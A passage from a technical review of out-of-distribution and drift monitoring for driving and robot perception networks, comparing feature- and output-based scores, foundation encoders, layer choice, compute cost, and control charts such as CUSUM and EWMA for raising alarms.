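| Energy | Driving network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Maximum logit | Driving network | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Nearest neighbour | Driving network | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm | Driving network | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Normalising flow | ImageNet ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
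| Normalising flow | ImageNet Swin-B | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian mixture | CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Normalising flow | CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Normalising flow | Grounding DINO Swin-B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On obstacles, Grounding DINO with a flow reached 0.95, while energy, an output score from the driving network, reached 0.50, the same as guessing. These results differ in both encoder and score, so they don't show that features work better than outputs. Nearest neighbours, a feature score, also did badly on the driving network, and the study didn't compute an output score from any of the foundation encoders.

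With a segmentation network, an image-level score also depends on how the monitor combines the logits from all the patches. Averaging would almost erase the signal from an obstacle that fills 1% of the image. But heavy fog covers the whole scene, so energy's AUROC of 0.49 on fog is surprisingly poor, and may be due more to how the scores were combined than to energy itself. GradNorm detected the fog almost perfectly using the same driving network, so the network's internals evidently contained information about it.

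A monitor does not need a foundation encoder to detect weather. With a flow on top, an ImageNet ResNet-50 beat CLIP's ResNet-50 on both fog and lens drops. CLIP did better on real obstacles and inserted objects, where broad training should help most. Grounding DINO beat the ImageNet Swin-B on every test, but its features combined the encoder's last three layers, which may explain part of the gap.

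In the obstacle test, the Lost and Found images come from different recordings than the normal images, so a monitor can score well by detecting the different street rather than the obstacle. Comparing obstacle images with empty images of the same roads would show which one it is detecting. The images with inserted objects avoid this problem because their backgrounds are Cityscapes scenes, but the image generator may leave traces that a sensitive density model can detect.

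### Does an unfamiliar scene mean worse driving perception?

A separate encoder doesn't measure the agent's mistakes, so its alarms are useful only if unfamiliar scenes are the ones the agent gets wrong. Keser and colleagues checked this with three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested on images of Indian streets. They used Grounding DINO with a flow to rank the Indian images by familiarity, then measured the networks' accuracy (mIoU, the overlap score described for HRNet) on the most familiar ones.

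| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Accuracy rose at every step for all three networks, so familiarity is somewhat predictive of errors. But discarding three quarters of the images raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only 5.8 points. The study didn't test a filter based on the segmentation network's own confidence, which might have done better or worse.

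The test also used a more lenient threshold than a deployed monitor would. On these streets, the same encoder and flow had an FPR95 of 0%. So although the ranking is informative in India, a monitor with its threshold set to accept 95% of German scenes would reject essentially every Indian image, including the quarter on which the network did best.

### Monitoring a detector through its own features

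The poor result for nearest neighbours on DeepLabv3+ doesn't rule out the agent's own encoder. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, in *SAFE* (2023), had already built a stronger monitor of this kind for object detectors. (The name also belongs to *SAFE* (2025), an unrelated failure detector for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions.)

For each object that the detector finds, the method crops the matching region from the feature maps of four layers and joins the results into one vector. A small network then classifies the vector as normal or abnormal. Training this network requires examples of abnormal features, which an engineer doesn't have in advance, so Wilson and colleagues made substitutes by adding a small adversarial perturbation to each training image, calculated to increase the detector's error. They then trained the network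 to distinguish the features of clean objects from those of perturbed ones. The detector stayed unchanged.

With a detector trained on American driving footage, the energy score accepted 55% of the unfamiliar objects from OpenImages as familiar, nearest neighbours accepted 45%, and the new method accepted 16%. With unfamiliar objects from the COCO collection, the rates were 60%, 47% and 33%. All three scores used the same ResNet-50 detector, so this is a fairer test of features against outputs than the Cityscapes comparison. With a detector of everyday objects and COCO as the unfamiliar set, however, the new method did worse than energy, with an AUROC of 80.3% compared with 83.7%.

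The driving result also mixes two kinds of shift, because the unfamiliar objects come from general photo collections and the normal ones from a car's camera. The method still missed unfamiliar objects that resembled known ones, such as an airplane that the detector labelled a truck.

Its main limitation for safety, which the runway monitor shares, is that it checks only the boxes the detector has drawn, so it can't warn of a pedestrian the detector missed.

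### Using both encoders

The two encoders can work in sequence. *Domain Feature Collapse* first uses a frozen DINOv2 to check whether an image comes from the right domain, such as satellite photographs, then passes the accepted images to a second detector that uses the classifier's own features. The first stage measures an image's distance to its 50th nearest training image, with the threshold set to accept 99% of the training images. The table shows results averaged over ten datasets, with nearest neighbours used in both stages. As in OpenOOD, FPR95 here is the share of normal images rejected.

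| Features | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own (ResNet-50) | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, then the classifier's own | 64.3% | 2.5% |

Using DINOv2 and the classifier in sequence detected foreign domains nearly as well as DINOv2 alone, and new classes as well as the classifier alone, which was only modestly good at it. Averaging their scores would risk making detection worse than using the stronger score alone. Some of DINOv2's success might come from similar images in its training data, but it also separated tissue slides from chest X-rays almost perfectly, and the researchers included the X-rays because they considered both domains new to DINOv2.

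Outliers in the normal data can make the first stage unreliable. In a dataset of rock photographs, a few odd training images, such as one of a marble countertop, loosened the threshold so much that FPR95 for other domains was 52.5%. Accepting 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered it to 27.9%. A robot's camera log will also contain outliers, so an engineer should look through the most extreme training images before fixing a threshold.

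Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, combine the encoders more closely and aim at a specific failure: a detector that misses a person. Their monitor watches YOLOv8, a fast object detector, with the help of DINO. It works in four steps:

1. It merges YOLOv8's feature maps at three resolutions, which serve to find small, medium and large objects.
2. It takes DINO's 768-number summary of the whole image and lets the detector's features draw on it through attention layers.
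3. Two small networks compress the detector's side and DINO's side to 64 numbers each, giving vectors a and b.
4. It computes the cosine of the angle between them, s = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and raises an alarm if s is too low.

YOLOv8 and DINO stay frozen. Only the other parts are trained, on about 58,000 COCO photographs, each labelled unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it and safe otherwise. Training moves the two vectors closer together for safe images and farther apart for unsafe ones.

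The design is meant to fail safely. If an unfamiliar image made either vector random, the cosine between the two would almost certainly fall below the threshold of 0.843 and trigger an alarm, because the cosine of two random directions in 64 dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.125. But an unfamiliar image may not produce a random vector. The two sides also aren't independent, because the detector's side already contains information from DINO.

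Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5% of safe images. They then measured YOLOv8's recall, which is the share of people it found, in the images the monitor accepted. The last column averages results over six altered styles: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | Learned from failures? | Recall, ordinary photographs | Recall, altered styles |
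|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbour, YOLOv8 features | No | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM, YOLOv8 features | No | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| ViM, DINO features | No | 65.2% | 31.7% |
| Classifier, DINO features | Yes | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| Classifier, both | Yes | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| Angle between the two | Yes | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the share of people missed in accepted images fell from 35.7% to 15.5%. Novelty scores barely helped with either encoder, which fits the earlier evidence that most errors on familiar data look normal. Failure labels helped only a little when the monitor used DINO's features alone. Adding the detector's own features made a large difference, so a monitor does seem to need information from inside the agent to predict the agent's mistakes.

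It is less clear how much DINO contributes, because the study did not include a classifier trained on YOLOv8's features alone with the same failure labels. An engineer would need that comparison before adding a second encoder. The angle added less than a point over an ordinary classifier that used both sets of features. The choice of foundation encoder also made little difference. DINO, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) all gave a recall between 84.4% and 85.1%, and DINO, the smallest, did best.

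Recall among accepted images can also make a monitor look better than it is. A photograph of a crowd is more likely to contain at least one missed person, so a monitor could raise recall by rejecting images of crowds, where a car most needs to detect people. The paper does not report the share of all images rejected or break down results by number of people.

The benefit shrank under distribution shift. In bad weather, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, against 68.3% for nearest neighbours. On sketches, ViM did better (34.1% against 29.5%). The paper's conclusion reports 85% recall for both familiar and new visual domains, but its results show an average of 34.2% for new ones. A monitor that learns from past failures is well suited to the conditions in which those failures occurred, but a novelty monitor may still be needed in other conditions.

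### Which layer to read

Most of the monitors described so far read the encoder's final features, but a network's layers differ greatly in what they preserve, and using more of them can add more noise than signal. Wilson and colleagues compared sets of layers in their everyday-object detector. The four layers they had chosen gave an FPR95 of 20.1% on OpenImages, compared with 26.7% for all 60 candidate layers and 66.1% for random sets of 16 that excluded the chosen four.

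The rule for choosing the four layers doesn't require unfamiliar images. Each layer lies on a residual connection and feeds into batch normalisation. Residual connections carry a layer's input forward, which helps preserve differences between images. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages from the training data, so it tends to produce abnormal values when the new data have different averages. The rule applies to networks like ResNet, but many transformers have no batch normalisation.

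Choosing a layer is difficult without such a rule. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that hidden layers of a small ResNet could detect shift, including covariate shift, much better than its logits. But it selected the best layer using labels that marked which images were unfamiliar, so the result is an upper limit on what an engineer could expect.

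Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, examined seven kinds of pre-trained encoder, including CLIP and DINOv2, with ImageNet as the normal data. The final layer was usually the best single choice. Combining it with a few earlier layers helped CLIP most and made little difference for ordinary supervised transformers. The method compares each layer's features with the class names to get a confidence score, then averages the scores across layers. It picks the combination of layers whose scores on normal images are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram.

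For CLIP's ViT-B/16, this lowered average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. Nearly all the gain came from two of the four test collections, textures (57.3% to 25.5%) and plants (30.7% to 16.0%). On one collection of scenes, FPR95 rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The selection rule is also only a heuristic, since a score that was the same for every image would be perfectly concentrated but detect nothing. The best combinations of layers differed between normal datasets, so a set that works on ImageNet may not suit a warehouse or a motorway.

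For a robot, the choice also depends on what the engineer wants to detect. As the medical tests suggested, early layers are a natural place to look for changes in appearance, such as fog or a dirty lens, while an unfamiliar object may show up only in deeper layers.

### What a second encoder costs

Reading the agent's own features takes little extra computation, but a second encoder adds a full pass through another network. Keser and colleagues timed their second encoder on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics processor, with full Cityscapes images of 2048 × 1024 pixels. The last column gives the results of repeating the obstacle test with a normalising flow.

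| Encoder | Images per second | Milliseconds per image | Obstacle images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 63.7 | 16 | 52% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 56.2 | 18 | 34% |
| DINOv2, ViT-G/14 | 35.3 | 28 | 46% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50x64 | 31.2 | 32 | 37% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 26.7 | 37 | 16% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 16.3 | 61 | 16% |

The smaller Grounding DINO encoder seems like the better choice. It took about 60% as long as the larger one, matched it on obstacles, and came within six points of it on every fog, night, rain and snow test. It was most clearly worse on inserted objects, accepting 20% of them while the larger encoder accepted 2%. A drone or a household robot has a much weaker processor than an A40, so these times are best used to rank the encoders by speed.

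The density models add little to this, with one apparent exception. The study rules out average similarity for real-time use because it compares each new image with every training image. That work is unnecessary. With ĥ for a feature vector divided by its length, as before,

(1/n) Σᵢ cos(h, hᵢ) = ĥ · [(1/n) Σᵢ ĥᵢ]

The term in square brackets doesn't depend on the new image, so the monitor can store it as a vector and compute the exact score with one multiplication per feature.

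Zimmermann and colleagues report no timings, but they note that running both YOLOv8 and DINO adds significant overhead and suggest checking only every few frames. This is reasonable for fog, which lasts for minutes, but riskier for an obstacle. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the monitor examines every fifth frame, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres between checks.

If the agent already runs on a foundation encoder, the monitor can read the same features without a second encoder pass. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), for example, trains small driving policies on frozen features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, another model trained on images and text. Sharing the encoder works only while it stays frozen, since fine-tuning can make it a poor detector, as it did with DINOv2. The monitor also loses the independence of a separate encoder, so an image that DINO encodes poorly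 would cause errors in both the policy and the monitor.

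## How do control charts turn scores into a drift alarm?

A monitor produces a series of scores, and an engineer has to decide how unusual a run of them must be to set off an alarm. Benchmark thresholds are little help, since at ten images a second the FPR95 threshold gives a false alarm every two seconds. Factory engineers have faced the same problem for about a century and use control charts, which track a measurement over time and signal when it leaves its normal range.

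Engineers judge a control chart by its average run length, the mean number of measurements before it signals. This should be long while the score distribution is unchanged and short after it shifts. The calculations below assume ten images a second and independent, normally distributed scores with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ. Real camera scores rarely meet these conditions, but assuming them makes the charts easy to compare.

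### Three-sigma limits

The simplest chart, the Shewhart chart, signals whenever a score x falls outside μ ± 3σ. Without drift, a normally distributed score does so with probability 0.0027. The average run length is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370 images, which means a false alarm about every 37 seconds at 10 images per second.

A Shewhart chart tests each score separately, which suits large, sudden changes. If mud on the lens raises the scores by 3σ, half of the new images score above the upper limit, and the chart signals after two images on average. If light fog raises them by 1σ, only 2.3% of images score above it, and the average delay is 44 images. A 1σ shift isn't especially small, since it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 on single images, about what the energy score reached on OpenOOD's near-OOD ImageNet test.

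### Charts with a memory

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the small deviations that a Shewhart chart ignores. With zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ as the standardised score of image i, it keeps two running totals, one for rises and one for falls:

Cᵢ⁺ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁⁺ + zᵢ − k)

Cᵢ⁻ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁⁻ − zᵢ − k)

Both totals start at 0, and the chart signals when either one exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the constant k at each step keeps pulling the totals back towards 0 while the scores only fluctuate around the mean. If the average score rises by more than k and stays there, the upper total climbs.

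The usual choice for k is half the shift δ that the engineer wants to catch. If the standardised scores have mean 0 before the change and δ after it, the evidence that a score z came from the shifted distribution is

log [p(z | shifted) / p(z | normal)] = δ(z − δ/2)

With k = δ/2, each step of the upper total is proportional to this evidence. According to Bourazas's university lectures, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), this choice gives the shortest delay in detecting a shift of size δ among all charts with the same average run length before the change.

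An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent scores more weight than old ones:

Eᵢ = λzᵢ + (1 − λ)Eᵢ₋₁

With λ = 0.2, the newest score gets 20% of the weight, the one before it 16%, and so on. The chart signals when Eᵢ leaves the range ±L√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is slightly narrower for the first few measurements. A small λ keeps more weight on older scores, much like a CUSUM, and λ = 1 turns the chart into a Shewhart chart.

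*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of Lawson's textbook *An Introduction to Acceptance Sampling and SPC with R* (2021), applies these charts to 15 simulated measurements whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. The table shows the results with k = 0.5, h = 5, λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938.

| Measurement | Standardised value | Upper CUSUM (limit 5) | EWMA (limit about 0.97) |
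|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 | 1.02 (signal) |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (signal) | 1.12 |

No value in the series comes near 3, so a Shewhart chart never signals. The EWMA signals before the CUSUM here by chance. The same chapter gives average run lengths for all three charts, and the EWMA and CUSUM, which both use past values, are almost equally fast on average.

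| Shift in the mean | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370.4 | 465.4 | 465.5 |
| 0.5σ | 155.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1σ | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 5σ | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects a 1σ shift in about one second, compared with 4.4 seconds for the Shewhart chart, while giving fewer false alarms. For shifts above 3σ, the Shewhart chart is faster. Engineers therefore often run both charts together. A car would need both because a wardrobe in the road may produce only a few extreme scores, while fog produces thousands of slightly raised ones.

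A false alarm every 47 seconds, or 77 an hour, is still far too many for a car. By a standard approximation, with k = 0.5, adding 1 to the CUSUM's limit h multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but delays detection of a one-sigma shift by only two images. An upper CUSUM with h at about 8.6 gives one false alarm an hour and detects the shift in about 18 images, or 1.8 seconds. A Shewhart chart with a single upper limit and the same false-alarm rate takes about 820 images, or 82 seconds.

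A lower CUSUM can be useful even when higher scores mean more unusual inputs, because scores that are too low can also indicate a problem. With the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance, for example, a camera that went black could produce a long run of unusually low scores.

Engineers can also make a CUSUM more sensitive just after a restart by starting both totals at h/2 instead of 0. This is useful when, for example, a technician has cleaned a lens but may not have fixed the problem. The change cuts the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 to 6.4 measurements, while the average run length before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

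### Charting the whole feature vector

The charts so far track one number per image. A feature vector contains hundreds or thousands, and charting each separately works badly. With 1,000 independent features on three-sigma charts, the chance that at least one gives a false signal on a given image is 1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰, or 93%. Wider limits would solve that problem, but separate charts would still miss unusual combinations. *Multivariate Control Charts*, another chapter of Lawson's textbook, has an example with two properties that normally rise and fall together. Separate charts show nothing wrong, but in two of the 20 groups of measurements the properties don't follow this pattern.

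Hotelling's T² chart can detect this. For a batch of n images with average feature vector h̄, the statistic is

T² = n(h̄ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h̄ − μ)

Here μ is the average feature vector in normal conditions and S is the covariance matrix. For a single image, T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the overall average μ. If the features are Gaussian and the engineer knows μ and S, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features, and the engineer can use this distribution to set the alarm limit.

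Averaging the feature vectors before measuring the distance can reveal a shift that is undetectable in single images. In the earlier example with 1,000 independent features, unfamiliar images shifted one feature by two standard deviations. That adds only 4 to a single image's squared distance, which averages 1,000 and has a standard deviation of about 45. Averaging the squared distances of 100 images reduces the standard deviation to about 4.5, so that increase is still just under one standard deviation. If the 100 feature vectors are averaged first and T² is computed from the result, the shift adds 400 to a statistic whose standard deviation is still about 45, an increase of nearly nine standard deviations.

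This gain depends on the features moving in the same direction in every image. Fog might well move them that way, but a series of different unfamiliar objects could push them in different directions, and averaging would then cancel much of the change.

Charts with a memory can likewise combine either distances or vectors over time. Bourazas describes one CUSUM that reduces each vector to its Mahalanobis distance before adding it up, and another that adds up the vectors and so retains the direction of the change. The multivariate EWMA averages the vectors. Its control limit has to come from simulation because successive averages share most of their data and are therefore correlated.

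The main drawback is the amount of reference data needed. As with the Mahalanobis distance, estimating S takes more images than there are features, and the alarm limit has to be wider when the estimates are rough. In an example from Bourazas with only three measurements per observation and 20 reference observations, the limit is 21.7, compared with 12.8 if the mean and covariance were known exactly. A monitor with 1,000 features would need many thousands of images to come close to the limit for a known mean and covariance.

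### Neighbouring frames are nearly copies

These run lengths assume that images are independent, but camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. A car might stop at a red light facing a shopfront that scores 1.5σ above the mean, as about one normal image in 15 does. Every frame then adds 1.0 to the upper CUSUM, which passes h = 5 on the sixth frame. The chart signals after 0.6 seconds, although the only change is that the car has stopped. A Shewhart chart is less affected because correlation doesn't change the share of normal frames outside its limits, but its false alarms arrive in bursts.

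A common model gives consecutive scores a correlation of ρ, scores two frames apart a correlation of ρ², and so on. The variance of an average over many frames is then larger than it would be for independent frames by a factor of about

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.95, a plausible value for slow-moving video, the factor is 39, so 1,000 frames contain about as much information as 26 independent images.

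Thinning is the easiest remedy. With ρ = 0.95, frames six seconds apart have a correlation of only about 0.05, so a monitor that charts one frame every six seconds can use the textbook limits. The CUSUM still takes ten measurements to detect a one-sigma shift, but that now means a minute, and false alarms come every 47 minutes. A one-minute delay may be acceptable for detecting a dirty lens, but it is too slow for an obstacle.

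Batching uses every frame by charting the average score over, say, ten seconds. If the 100 frames in a batch were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of σ/10. With ρ = 0.95, the standard deviation is about 0.56σ, so limits calculated from σ/10 would be more than five times too narrow. An engineer can avoid this mistake by measuring how much batch averages vary in normal driving and setting the limits from that.

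Another approach is to model the correlation and chart only what the previous frame didn't predict:

eᵢ = zᵢ − ρzᵢ₋₁

These residuals are nearly independent, but a lasting change in the scores can be hard to see in them. With ρ = 0.95, a sudden one-sigma rise in the scores shifts the first residual by 3.2 residual standard deviations. It shifts later residuals by only 0.16, because the model's predictions then include most of the rise. A gradual change doesn't produce the large initial jump.

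Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, simulated series of 100 independent, normally distributed measurements and tested for a change in the mean after every measurement from the 20th on. Each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, but 23% of the series set off at least one false alarm. Sequential tests adjust their thresholds for repeated testing. They usually still assume independent measurements, so a camera monitor would have to thin or batch its frames first.

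None of these remedies fixes the problem that typical scores differ between tunnels, motorways and car parks, all of which can occur in one normal journey. The most convincing check is to replay complete recordings of normal journeys through the monitor and count the false alarms.

### Limits that are too narrow

Engineers also have to estimate μ and σ, and a small error in σ can greatly change how often false alarms occur. If the estimate of σ is 10% too low, the intended three-sigma limits lie at 2.7σ, and the average run length before a false alarm falls from 370 to 144.

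Lawson's chapter deals with this by widening the limits. With 100 reference measurements, raising the EWMA's L from 2.938 to 3.384 gives 90% confidence that the average run length before a false alarm will be at least the intended 465. This only slightly delays detection of a real shift. For a camera, the 100 measurements must be effectively independent, so they can't come from ten seconds of continuous video.

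An early test of these methods used medical images, which arrive slowly and come from different patients. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) simulated a hospital that processes 100 images a day for 60 days. In one test, the normal images were horizontal CT slices of the body and the unfamiliar images were vertical slices. Unfamiliar images made up 0–1% of each day's total in the first month and 3–5% in the second. The researchers scored each image by the cosine similarity between its features and the average training features, then charted the daily average score.

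The CUSUM signalled two days after the change. The three-sigma chart signalled only on day 37. That signal may have been real, although the researchers suspected a fluke because the following days were back within the chart's limits. Suppose each vertical slice scores six standard deviations from the mean. Raising the share of these slices from 0.5% to 4% then moves the daily average by 0.21 standard deviations of a single image. Because a daily average of 100 images varies only a tenth as much as a single image, this is a shift of about two sigma on the chart. After a shift of that size, a three-sigma chart signals on only about one day in six, so it takes about six days to detect the shift, and most of the days after a signal fall within its limits.

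A second test used chest X-rays as the normal images and other kinds of scan as the unfamiliar ones. The share of unfamiliar images rose from 0–1% to 2–4%, and the CUSUM signalled within a day or two. The daily averages moved to one side of the mean and stayed there, but didn't cross the three-sigma limits. A third test mixed children's chest X-rays into a stream of adult ones. The CUSUM detected the change quickly, but it had already given several false signals.

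The results support using a CUSUM to detect a small, lasting change. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because a chart that raised one every three weeks on average could plausibly go 30 normal days without any. The CT test was also easy in one respect, because the researchers had trained the encoder on labelled examples of both horizontal and vertical slices.

The name "three-sigma" can be misleading. In the same study, the limits caught 98% of the unfamiliar images when applied to individual CT slices, but they also rejected 15% of the normal ones. With normally distributed scores and accurate limits, they would be expected to reject only 0.27%. In a day with four unfamiliar slices, staff would have seen about four correct alarms and 15 false ones.

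### Charts designed for network features

Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2023), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, avoided assuming that scores are normally distributed by using data depth, a measure of how central a point is within a cloud of reference points. One version, projection depth, searches many directions for the one in which the new feature vector lies farthest from the cloud's median, relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. The farther out the vector lies, the lower its depth. The chart then ranks the new image's depth among those of the training images in its predicted class, and signals if it falls in the lowest 5%.

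The main test used a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 90% accuracy. The unfamiliar images showed kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets. For comparison, the researchers applied the Mahalanobis distance to the softmax outputs of the same network. The table gives the share of images on which each chart signalled.

| Reference images per class | Depth of features: normal | Depth of features: unfamiliar | Softmax outputs: normal | Softmax outputs: unfamiliar |
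|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47% | 91% | 57% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 39% | 86% | 44% | 87% |
| 4,000 | 31% | 79% | 33% | 79% |

The intended false-alarm rate was 5%, so both charts raised far too many alarms on normal images. Some of those alarms were useful, because the depth charts signalled on most of the images the network mislabelled. But even with the largest reference set, the feature chart also signalled on about a quarter of the images the network labelled correctly. One likely reason is that the researchers chose the training images with the highest softmax confidence as references. These images were unusually typical, so ordinary ones looked abnormal by comparison. Adding less typical references reduced both false alarms and detections.

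The feature chart's advantage over the output chart almost vanished with 4,000 reference images. In this test, the choice of reference images mattered more than whether the chart used features or outputs.

Like a Shewhart chart, the depth chart evaluates each image separately. The sequential method that Ackerman and colleagues tested in 2020 uses the whole history of the stream. They averaged the features of 16 images at a time and measured how far each average was from the training set's average. After each batch, the method checks every possible point at which the stream might have changed, compares the distances before and after it, and raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises over time to keep the chance of a false alarm constant at each new batch. The method also estimates when the change began, so an engineer knows which recordings to examine.

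This guarantee applies to each batch separately. If each batch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, one occurs every 1,000 batches on average, or about every 27 minutes for a camera that fills a batch in 1.6 seconds.

The researchers tried 15 combinations of image categories, such as animals followed by plants, with the change starting at batch 60. They compared the sequential method with an older one that repeatedly tested the two halves of a moving window. When the new category gradually replaced the old one over 21 batches, the older method took 13 or 14 batches on average to detect the change, depending on the distance measure, but with one of the two measures, more than half of its signals were false. The sequential method gave no false alarms but took 18 to 20 batches, by which time roughly nine in ten images belonged to the new category. After a sudden change, it took about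 seven batches, or 112 images.

### Single images against windows of aerial photographs

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared single-image scores with tests on groups of images, with drones in mind. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others that showed the same kinds of scene. This is largely a covariate shift, and it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 98.2% on the original collection to 84.4% on UCMerced, one of the new ones.

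The single-image scores detected this shift poorly. The table gives results for four of the six scores tested on the same ResNet-18, with timings from an Nvidia T4 graphics processor.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.724 | 83.0% | 0.25 |
| Maximum logit | 0.726 | 83.4% | 0.15 |
| ReAct | 0.732 | 83.9% | 0.69 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.773 | 85.4% | 3.71 |

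The researchers then grouped the features of 16, 32 or 64 images into windows and used two-sample tests to compare each window with reference data. Detection generally improved with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift in a high proportion of windows even with 16 images, whereas one based on the Hellinger distance did badly with small windows. The main results cover only windows that had shifted. Without the false-alarm rate on ordinary windows, it is hard to tell a sensitive test from one that raises alarms too readily.

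The study's timings also leave out the time it takes to collect each group of images. At ten images a second, a window of 16 takes 1.6 seconds to fill and a window of 64 takes 6.4 seconds. The study's photographs showed separate scenes, but frames from a real flight overlap, so longer windows would be needed to gather the same amount of information.

A control chart might detect a distribution shift using scores that are too weak to reveal it reliably in a single image. If the scores were normally distributed, with the same spread before and after the shift, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC of 0.773 would correspond to a shift of 1.06σ in the mean score, and softmax confidence's AUROC of 0.724 to a shift of 0.84σ. A CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would then need about nine independent images to detect the change with the Mahalanobis score and about 14 with softmax confidence. At ten images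 a second, the Mahalanobis score, which uses the encoder's features, would raise the alarm about half a second sooner.

### How slow drift can escape

A camera mounting that loosens or a lens that gathers dust may change the images over weeks. CUSUM charts suit gradual change, and *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) describes detecting it as their primary use. But a chart can detect gradual change only if its baseline stays fixed.

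Suppose dust raises the scores steadily by 1σ over an hour. A monitor that compares each minute with the one before it measures a difference of 0.017σ. Even if all 600 images in each minute were independent, random variation in that difference would be more than three times as large. Comparing with a moving average over the previous ten minutes doesn't help much. The current scores stay about 0.1σ above that average however long the drift continues, well below the k = 0.5 that the CUSUM subtracts at each step. Against a fixed baseline, the same drift reaches 1σ by the end of the hour, which a CUSUM detects easily. Ackerman and colleagues compared each batch with the previous one in earlier work, then switched to comparing it with the training set because they expected changes to be easier to identify.

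Refitting the baseline on recent data can hide a change that has already happened. If half of the new reference images come from a distribution shifted by 2σ, the estimated mean rises by 1σ and the estimated standard deviation grows to 1.41σ. The shifted images are then only 0.71 standard deviations above the new mean, and a CUSUM with the usual settings would take about 22 images to detect them instead of four. If all the reference images are shifted, the new baseline matches the shifted distribution and the CUSUM can't detect the change.

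Zamzmi and colleagues see updating as an advantage because thresholds calculated from new data can adapt, while fixed ones become obsolete. Malinovskaya and colleagues warn that new data could contaminate the reference sample, and leave open when to update it. A hospital that buys a new scanner needs a new baseline, and so does a robot with a new camera, but engineers can't tell from the scores alone whether the network still works on the new images. They can check its accuracy on a labelled sample before accepting a new baseline, and can keep a second chart running against the original baseline to catch a large change that builds up over many small updates.

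## Do feature monitors give robots useful warning of failure?

A robot's actions affect what its camera sees next. If a gripper closes slightly to one side of a cup and knocks it over, the next images may show a scene that never appeared in training. The robot's control policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the images even further from the training data. Errors add up even without this feedback. A policy with a 0.2% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each of 300 steps finishes the task only 55% of the time.

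An operator needs warning that the current attempt will fail, early enough to step in before, for example, the robot breaks a cup. A false alarm at any point interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded.

Output monitors also get more information from a robot policy than from a classifier. Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, carry out the first few, and then plan again from a new image. A monitor can compare the overlapping parts of two successive plans, or sample several plans from the same image and measure how much they differ.

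Failed attempts often last longer than successful ones, which makes monitors hard to compare fairly. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, a successful attempt stops when the robot finishes, while a failed one runs until the time limit. A monitor that only counted seconds would separate the two perfectly. *SAFE*, which introduced a failure detector for vision-language-action models (VLAs), avoids this problem by scoring every attempt at a task at the point when the shortest one ended.

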